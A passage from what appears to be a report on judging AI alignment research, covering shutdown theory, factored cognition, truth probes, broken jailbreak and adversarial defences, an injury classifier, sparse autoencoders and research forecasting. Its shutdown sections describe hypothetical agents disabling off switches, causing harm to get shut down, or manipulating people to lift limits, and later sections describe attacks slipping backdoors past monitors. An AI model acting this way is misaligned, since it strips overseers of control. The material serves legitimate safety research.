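For some directions, no small setting has the feature that matters. For example, no small model is known to do gradient hacking unprompted. Researchers could train a model to imitate it and test a defence on that model. Failure would be a good reason to doubt the defence, but success would show only that it works against the imitation.

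Other directions, such as developing a new threat model or theory of agency, don't produce a score. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also expect some failures to appear only during work that lasts for days. Such failures may be measurable, but they take too long to appear for a method that depends on trying hundreds of ideas for half an hour each.

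Judging whether a whole system is safe may be the hardest case because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, nobody can directly measure how well an agent does it. A small experiment can test the agent only on easier tasks, and someone still has to judge whether its skill carries over to the harder one.

Some of these directions rest on a broad claim that a small experiment could refute. If the claim is that a supervision method works for any student and any task, one failure on code would disprove it. The proposer may reply that the method would work on a more capable model. The funder should then ask what result on an existing model would change the proposer's mind. If there isn't one, experiments can't screen the direction yet.

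## Theoretical alignment ideas that met serious objections

When no experiment can test a direction, people have to look for its flaws by argument. Such arguments are well documented for three ideas from alignment theory. The goal of both utility indifference and the off-switch game is an AI that lets people switch it off. Factored cognition is the hope that people can split a hard judgement into easy ones.

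### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

An AI pursuing a goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator before defecting. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's *utility function*, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome, so that the AI would value detonation exactly as much as continuing to run.

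Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 10 for finishing its work and 0 if someone shuts it down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can disable the button, but doing so lowers its payoff by 1. Leaving the button alone gives an average payoff of 5 and disabling it gives 9, so the agent disables it. If the agent also gets 10 when someone shuts it down, leaving the button alone gives 10 and disabling it still gives 9, so the agent has no reason to disable the button.

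The size of the reward for shutdown matters, because if shutdown gave the agent 20 units of utility, it would give up 1 to make sure someone pressed the button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it.

Armstrong's method sets the adjustment to the agent's utility automatically. Let *X* be the event that triggers shutdown. In every world where *X* happens, the method subtracts the agent's expected utility given *X* and adds its expected utility if *X* does not happen. The two cases then have the same expected utility, whatever the original goals were. A large part of the appeal was that nobody has to understand the agent's goals or define "defection".

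Soares and colleagues tried a version of this in a small model. The agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It shuts down when they press the button, and it won't give up any of its ordinary utility to change the chance of a press. But they also found two serious problems.

The first objection can be shown with a coin toss. The agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5. Suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility without a press is 10. The utility it gets for shutdown rises to match, so it also gets 10 after tails. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. More generally, the agent has a reason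 to arrange its own shutdown after bad news and to remove anything that would shut it down after good news.

The other problem is that the agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds obey the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and adding this safeguard would take a little extra time. The agent won't add it. Machines that keep running after the button is pressed make shutdown worse, but the compensating term in its utility function rises to cancel the loss, so the agent loses no utility by leaving the safeguard out.

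A first version of the paper came out in October 2014, according to *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These objections appeared in this form about four years later.

The original proposal has a good reply to the coin problem. Armstrong wanted *X* to be something like a quantum measurement, which the agent can't influence, and he compared only worlds with the same history up to *X*, so if the coin has already landed tails, the payment reflects tails. But a real shutdown button depends on people, whom an agent can influence. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about the button might solve the coin problem, but they considered the machinery problem harder. Armstrong adapted his idea further in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). According to Soares and colleagues, this version avoids the machinery problem but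 still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

*Human Control* (2023) later proved that indifference can ensure a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions, but only if the agent and everything it has built can still shut down, whatever the agent did earlier. The proof therefore assumes that the machinery problem does not arise. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead relaxes the requirements by letting an agent encourage its own shutdown, which could be desirable if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The agent could then build the arm that presses on tails without breaking a rule, but removing one that presses on heads could still break one.

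Players in a builder-breaker game could have found the coin problem in 2010, because the counterexample needs only one coin and two possible actions. A critic who checked the proof line by line would probably have missed it, because the theorem holds under its assumptions. The problem arises when the agent can influence the event that shuts it down.

### Deferring to people because the goal is uncertain

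Soares and colleagues also considered making an agent uncertain about its own utility function, but rejected the idea, concluding that it was unlikely to lead to a general understanding of *corrigibility*, the property of cooperating with correction. For example, programmers might tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

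*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, November 2016) builds a theory on a robot's uncertainty about what is best for a person. The robot tries to do what is best, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

As an invented example, suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The person knows which value is correct.

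| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring works best because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning explains why free information never makes a rational decision worse on average. The robot needs no compensating reward or special rule about shutdown. It also has a reason to treat a person pressing the switch differently from a lightning strike, because only the person's choice is evidence of what the person wants.

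But if the person chooses wrongly with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which beats switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%. A more confident robot defers only if the person makes far fewer mistakes. If it is 95% sure the action is worth +10, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it defers only if *e* is below about 9.5%. This is sometimes the right behaviour, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

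Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Its incentive to defer is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the probability that the person allows the action, *π*′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's true value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty therefore helps only if the person's choices depend on the action's true value. A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is still necessary for deference when people have limited rationality and can only communicate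 their preferences to the robot.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raised the main objection about ten months after the off-switch paper. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game.) The robot defers because it expects to learn something from the person, and an error in its model can remove that expectation. Suppose a programmer's sign error makes the robot in the example above count the −20 as +20. It now expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 from acting and sees no case in which switching off would be better. If there is even a 1% chance that the person will press the switch by mistake, deferring is worth slightly less than 14. The robot therefore disables the switch, and the real average result is −2 instead of 6.

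In Carey's own game, a tenth of robots have a similar error. A risky action earns 2 or loses 50 with equal probability, and a faulty robot counts the loss as a large gain. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which outweighs everything the robot can earn in the others. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. Forcing the robot to obey the button helps until the robot finds a way to avoid situations where anyone can press it. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, which worked when avoiding the button brought the robot a small loss but failed when it brought a tiny gain, such as the chance to reuse the button's hardware.

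Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues had already proposed a partial answer in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, also from 2017. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying after the trial. This should catch the sign error in the example, since the person would block about 40% of such actions while the robot's model would predict almost none.

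Carey replied that the test relies on the robot's model of the world. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. During the trial it concludes that it predicts every order perfectly, and afterwards it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, it ignores shutdown orders permanently. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if much of the system was wrong. He thought it was feasible to describe such a system within the same framework.

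Deference can also fail in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that an agent that learns from human corrections may have an incentive to manipulate people into removing the limits on what it does.

A version of Carey's objection predates the off-switch game. In the drug example, the programmers are wrong about how the agent should learn what people want, and the agent's uncertainty doesn't help them correct that mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of wrong models to future work. A critic with a list of known objections, or a reviewer who asked what would happen if each assumption were false, could have raised this objection as soon as the proposal appeared. A simulation that gave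 the robot a correct model would not have revealed the problem, because the theorem holds in that case.

This is also the best-documented example here of a dismissed idea that later proved useful, though only in theory. The model gives a precise reason for a machine that is uncertain about its goals to accept correction, and researchers were still extending it in 2025. Nobody has shown that it produces a reliable off switch for a powerful AI. Soares and colleagues had a good objection, but a funder who rejected the whole approach because of it would also have turned down the work that led to the theorem.

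### Splitting hard judgements into easy ones

The *factored cognition* hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces, each of which someone can solve without seeing the rest. Iterated amplification relies on this hypothesis. A person answers a hard question with help from copies of a model that handle smaller questions. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers and repeat the process with this better model. The approach is appealing because developers can collect many examples of ten minutes' careful human work but very few of ten years' work, and because nobody has to understand the whole solution if people can check every small step.

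Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, tested part of this hope on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

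The analysis covered 49 arguments, which averaged about four steps each. Of these, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Using the full arguments and the best settings, Ought accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones. Under these settings, a step passed only if its lowest rating was above about 23%.

Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed widely about individual steps, so the screen may be worse at avoiding false positives than it looks. When Ought instead required about three-quarters of the judges to rate a step above 50%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much better than the 49% in the whole set.

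Ought also examined nine false claims that passed. In eight cases, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims supporting it established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The other expert could see this gap but could only answer with quotations, and no quotation showed that evidence was missing.

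Other evidence was spread too widely to divide. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that the activists were older, but the clues were scattered across the text. Judges also rejected some true claims for the same reason, for example when a long description implied praise that no single sentence expressed.

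Requiring every step to pass also makes long, sound arguments less likely to be accepted. If each valid step has an independent 90% chance of being approved by judges, a sound four-step argument passes 66% of the time and a sound 20-step argument only 12%.

The theoretical objections, Christiano's counterexample of a search too large to divide and the problem of obfuscated arguments, came from outside Ought's experiment. Defenders can fairly reply that the experiment was far too small to refute amplification, which might use enormous trees of questions and let models do much of the splitting. For the same reason, success on four-step arguments would have been weak evidence for amplification.

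Ought published its results in January 2020, a little over a year after Christiano and colleagues described iterated amplification in a 2018 paper. It hoped to show that deeper arguments would make judges more accurate and to move from single reviews to whole collections of books. The researcher Wei Dai later asked, in the discussion under *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), what had happened to the planned experiments, since the published ones were not conclusive, but he got no reply there. Ought went on to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and argued for training AI systems on the quality of each step of their work, not only the final result.

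In this case, the small experiment was the useful screen. It quickly showed that people may not notice when a set of subclaims that looks complete leaves something out, a problem that could be easy to miss in an abstract argument.

### Refuted, narrowed or abandoned

The objections refuted some claims and limited others, so it would be misleading to call all three ideas failures. The coin toss refutes only the claim that one formula for combining ordinary goals with a shutdown goal meets every requirement. Counterexamples likewise refuted many specific ELK proposals. Utility indifference as a whole still has the properties its theorem describes when the agent can't influence the shutdown event. Carey's objection doesn't disprove the off-switch theorem, but it shows that a developer can't rely on the theorem without a good reason to trust the robot's model.

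Ought's work on human judges belongs in another category because the organisation moved on before anyone had shown whether factored cognition could work at scale. Researchers stop for many reasons, including money, staff and more attractive tools, so the end of a programme is weak evidence that its central idea was unsound. A screen that learned from past projects would make errors if it counted every discontinued project as a false positive.

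### Why these cases give no failure rate

This section includes only ideas that drew a published, detailed objection or had a disappointing published result, so we can't use them to estimate how often alignment ideas fail. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 100 ideas fail, and that researchers write detailed accounts of half the failures but only a tenth of the successes. The record would contain 15 failures and seven successes, a failure rate of 68% instead of 30%. The record could also understate the failure rate, because many bad ideas are dropped after a conversation and never written down.

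Wrongly rejected ideas are even harder to count. We can count uncertainty over goals as one because another group developed it despite Soares and colleagues' dismissal. If nobody had, the dismissal would look correct. The known delays before objections were published are also a biased sample. One objection took ten months and another took four years, but an average of such figures leaves out every flaw that nobody has found yet.

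Hindsight makes the successful objections look easier to find than they were. Armstrong listed several worries in 2010. His calculation might divide zero by zero if the AI worked out that one outcome was impossible. People might be unable to sort possible worlds as the method required. Another agent might threaten to blow up any AI that used the method, and a self-improving AI might undermine it in some other way. The last worry was close to the machinery problem, but a reader in 2010 had no obvious way to know that it deserved the most attention. The suggestions above about which screen could have caught each flaw also rely on hindsight.

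## Empirical methods that worked at first and then failed

People raised objections to the theoretical ideas before anyone could test them at scale. Four empirical methods gave encouraging results at first, then showed problems when someone designed a harder test. People know these cases because the methods disappointed them, so, as with the theoretical ideas, we can't use them to estimate a failure rate. But we have a better record of what each early test missed.

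### Contrast-consistent search

A language model may write something false, perhaps because it is imitating a common misconception, even though its internal activity contains the right answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for reading the answer from that activity without labelled examples. If it worked, it would help with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody can label the cases in which people are fooled.

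Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". They recorded the model's activations for both and subtracted the average activation for each ending, so that the final word alone would not distinguish them. Then they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

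[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. Without it, the probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. The second term penalizes that strategy by 0.25 per question.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when Burns and colleagues asked the models directly. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap. CCS also seemed robust to misleading prompts. When the prompt included wrong answers to other questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The other models mostly weren't misled by these prompts, so this result depends on a single model.

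Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in this way, whereas Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than truth would be. Suppose a probe gives *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms are zero and the probe gets a perfect score without having learned anything about truth.

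The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the probe was meant to detect whether a film review was positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, and the probes learned that opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was weaker unless the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

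This problem didn't show up in the original datasets because truth happened to be the most prominent difference between the paired statements. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main direction of variation in data, doesn't use consistency. Yet it was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments, according to an analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite. So the consistency argument, which was the main reason to hope that CCS would work on questions people can't answer, had contributed very little to its performance.

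Later results have mostly confirmed the objection. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually beats chance when there is no earlier conversation, but after a long conversation it usually does worse than chance on questions relevant to that conversation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method that also needs no labels. It scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while CCS scored 63.0%.

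A better score on such benchmarks doesn't show that a method has solved the problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026) tested a range of methods on harder data. In some datasets, another feature was more prominent than truth. In others, nearly all the training examples had the same answer, and one dataset included political claims with no definite answer. No method reliably did well on any of these challenges.

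CCS failed at its original aim but still had some value, since one of Wen and colleagues' automated researchers used it in a high-scoring weak-to-strong method.

### Defences against adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model fail, such as an image with changes too small for a person to notice. In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted several papers on defences against such images. The papers claimed high robustness even against an attacker with full access to the model.

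In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defences against adversarial examples, under the rules each team had set for its attacker. Seven of the defences relied on disrupting the standard automated search for adversarial examples, which left the examples themselves in place. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

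The original evaluations measured whether a particular attack succeeded, so a broken attack made a model look robust. Athalye and colleagues suggested ways to check the attack itself. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, it isn't working properly. An attacker who knows more about the model should also do at least as well as one who knows less.

Both defences without the flaw used *adversarial training*, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Under attack, one still classified 47% of images correctly and the other 15%. Both figures are modest, but the new attacks did not contradict the claims made for the stronger defence, whose developers had already run all the checks.

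*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that it had become common for researchers to treat a defence with none of the five warning signs as free of gradient obfuscation. The list does not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had cautioned, so a defence can pass it and still have the flaw.

Defences for language models failed in much the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When attackers adapted to each defence and used considerable resources, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Athalye and colleagues' study had appeared seven years earlier, so publishing a lesson evidently isn't enough to make people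 apply it.

Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it stronger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of eight defences against three attacks. The adapted attack did at least as well as the ordinary one in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, where a team that tried only the adapted version would have overestimated its defence. An attack may fail because it is poor rather than because the defence is strong, so it is worth trying several.

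Some of these defences may still be worth using against attackers who won't put in much effort. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests published safeguards harder than the original papers did, and fairly presents the results as the outcome of a harder test, not as a correction. If the evidence for a defence covers only one kind of attacker, a screen should reject the claim that it stops all attackers, but need not reject the defence itself.

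### An adversarially trained injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a language task in which a single failure would count as a catastrophe. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022), one model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. The team trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, at first by hand and later with a tool that suggested wording changes, and the team retrained the classifier on these examples.

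This doubled the time that contractors needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier could also be very strict without making the stories noticeably worse. Redwood announced the work in May 2022.

In September, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of the announcement had been "too positive". One team member had used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a passage that the classifier got blatantly wrong. In it, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. The classifier had also learned little from the contractors' examples. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified as harmless more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples, most of which contained injuries.

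This is partly because Redwood had told the contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which led them to write borderline cases. In one, a character's remark only implies that her companion slit someone's throat the day before. The time it takes to find a borderline failure is a poor measure of protection against blatant ones. Redwood also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks without becoming more robust to anything else.

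On ordinary text, the classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set both before any adversarial training and after all of it. The strict cut-off, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, was already preventing most misses before that training. Two misses are too few to measure progress, since they are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling was an inefficient way to measure such rare failures.

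Redwood's own training choices might explain the weak results, so it did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. The classifier was small and often failed because it didn't understand the text. A larger model would have scored better, but using one would have taught the team little about alignment. Redwood still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, and turned to simpler tasks that a program could check. The project is decent evidence that high reliability is hard to reach, but weak evidence about what a better-run project could achieve.

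### Sparse autoencoders

A model's activations are long lists of numbers, and a single concept may be spread across many numbers in a list. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns, called latents, drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to a concept a person could name. At their most ambitious, they hoped the latents would account for everything the model represents, including dangerous concepts nobody had thought to look for.

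The case for SAEs looked strong in 2024. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.) cited findings that SAEs were effective at discovering interpretable features without labels. Rajamanoharan and Conmy's team, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, named scaling up SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals. Other researchers had used SAEs to remove a bias from a classifier and to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) pointed out that each of these studies examined a single example and that their comparisons varied in rigour.

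In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. They tested the detectors on types of request and jailbreak that were not in the training data. They expected a detector that used only a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental features of the training data and so work better on new cases.

A linear probe trained directly on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new cases. A detector that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new cases. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

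The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team removed these differences before the test. Otherwise the linear probe might have relied on them. But Smith and colleagues thought that with more time they could have found the differences without SAEs.

Early SAE researchers had no list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with. They could measure how readable the latents were and how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations, but neither measure shows that SAEs are more useful than a simpler tool. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues report that they kept finding promising results for SAEs, which disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They add that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide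 to performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith and colleagues' team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, based on more than one experiment. Other groups had reported disappointing results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour, and most of the successes were on narrow or contrived tasks. The team still considered SAEs useful for exploring mysterious behaviour.

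Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the test had little to do with whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector, because using fewer concepts doesn't necessarily make a detector generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a detector may use. This could help when no labelled data separates two explanations of a model's answer, such as that it is reporting what it believes or what it thinks a person believes.

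Marks had used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a classifier without any data that isolated gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests. Another participant doubted that a lack of suitable data would be a problem in practice, since developers could put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

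*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether SAEs find the right concepts. SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features used to build an artificial dataset. Real models may represent concepts differently, so this figure may not apply to them, but the result is hard to reconcile with the hope of a complete dictionary. It weakens Marks's view less, because he already treated SAEs as a rough way to group activations and didn't need a complete dictionary.

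### What the early tests had in common

The table compares the four cases. The last column depends on hindsight and names the cheapest check that could have exposed the problem.

| Case | Early evidence | Decisive later test | Years between | Cheapest screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% accuracy without labels | Random words and opinions in the prompts | 1 | Put an irrelevant feature into the formula |
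| Image defences | High robustness in the authors' own tests | Attacks adapted to each defence | Less than 1 | Check that an unlimited attack succeeds |
| Injury classifier | Twice as long to find a failure | A search for a blatant failure | About 0.4 | The same search, which took 40 minutes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Readable latents and single-example successes | Detecting new kinds of harmful request | About 1.5 | Train a linear probe on the same data |

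Weak baselines made three of the methods look better than they were. Burns and colleagues compared CCS mainly with the models' own answers, but the most informative baseline was a method that ignored consistency. The injury classifier needed to outperform an untrained version with the same strict cut-off, and SAEs needed to outperform a linear probe. All three of these baselines were easy to run.

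The methods' developers also designed most of the early tests, which can cause problems even when the developers are honest. Redwood corrected its own claims, and Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative results although they had wanted SAEs to do better. Their later tests were better because the researchers looked for cases where the method might fail. A funder could pay a second team to look for such cases from the start, or ask the proposer to name the test most likely to break the method.

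The early metrics also didn't fully measure what researchers wanted to know. One measured accuracy on questions that people can answer, but the goal was to find out what a model knows when people can't check. Another measured whether a defense defeated one automated search, which doesn't show that it would resist an attacker. Either metric could improve for reasons unrelated to the goal. A reviewer can often spot such a reason before work begins by asking how a useless method could score well.

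The objection to CCS was the only one that could have been found without an experiment, by examining the formula. A reviewer who found it in 2022 would still have been wrong to reject the proposal outright, because training might have favoured truth over the other features that fit the formula. Adding a few random words to the prompts would have tested this.

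## Forecasting which directions will work

Researchers learn more from a hard test if someone has forecast how likely the method is to pass, and they can then score the forecaster too. But a research direction has no single outcome. Two people could watch the same five years of research and still disagree about whether "Hiding what a control scaffold reveals will make AI safer" had come true. To turn the claim into a question they can forecast, someone has to state who will measure what, by what date, and which results count as "yes".

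### Three questions about one direction

A funder could start by forecasting a near-term milestone in the scaffold study. The forecast could be whether, by June 2027, attackers who know the scaffold's exact settings will get backdoors past the monitor at a rate at least ten percentage points higher than attackers who have only the specification. The answer will be known within months and easy to check, but it will apply only to today's models in a staged attack.

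An independent re-test is more relevant but slower. A funder could ask forecasters whether, by the end of 2028, a team with no members from the original team will repeat the comparison on a newer model and find a gap at least half as large. A "yes" would show that the result did not depend on one model or one team's choices. If nobody repeats the study, the rules could count that as a "no", in which case forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will repeat it, or cancel the question, in which case the funder learns nothing.

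The funder could also name a panel of five researchers now and ask forecasters whether, in October 2031, at least three of the panel will judge that the study led a major developer to make a worthwhile change to its monitoring. This question is closest to what the funder wants to know, but the answer comes long after the funding decision. Forecasters would be predicting the panel's opinion, which may be wrong. TASTE's researchers often disagreed about which proposal was better, so the answer could depend on who is on the panel.

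To check whether the answer to the quick question helps predict the answer to the slow one, the funder can ask forecasters for two probabilities of a favourable panel verdict, one if the study reaches the milestone and one if it does not. The milestone is worth waiting for if the probabilities are 30% and 10%, but hardly matters if they are 21% and 19%.

### Scoring a forecast

Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The most common one is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

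Suppose a forecaster believes the scaffold study has a 14% chance of reaching its milestone. A forecast of 14% scores 0.74 if the study reaches it and 0.02 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.12. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.14, and one of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

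If the true chance is 14% on every question, an honest forecaster scores only 0.02 better per question than someone who always says "never". If the questions are also independent, it takes about a hundred of them for that expected advantage to reach twice its standard error, so a funder with ten resolved questions can't tell the two forecasters apart.

### Predicting which idea will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of research results on pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as better, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it an agent that searched for related papers, and tested it on 1,585 other pairs that people had checked.

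To keep the answers from leaking, the team left results out of the descriptions and let the search agent retrieve only papers from before 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. Every test pair included at least one idea published after that date. The system was right on 77% of the pairs.

Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, in groups of five, on topics they knew. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the system, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The researchers who turned out to be best on each topic were right 60% of the time, still below the system. Individual researchers matched their group's majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

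Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas from the ideation study that preceded Si and colleagues' work on execution. Researchers had carried out each idea, and the system had to predict whether the idea beat its baseline. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). This is the cleanest test because nothing about these ideas was online, but with so few pairs the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%.

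Smaller models can learn this task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1%, while GPT-5 without such training reached 61.1%. Both papers count an answer as wrong if it changes with the order of the ideas, so random guessing would score about 25%. This scoring makes untrained models look worse than they are. Wen and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 52% before fine-tuning as no better than guessing, but it may reflect some skill.

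The small model's training and test ideas came from the same years. On newer benchmarks outside language processing, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, and the best of the team's other versions reached 49.1%. Harder pairs may explain part of the drop, since the main test excluded pairs of ideas with very similar scores and the newer one did not. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the best version scored 67.5%, but it often gave superficial reasons, such as claiming that one idea was more recent when the descriptions contained no dates. Reviewers can't do much with a forecast whose stated reason is plainly not the real one, whereas they can check a critic's objection.

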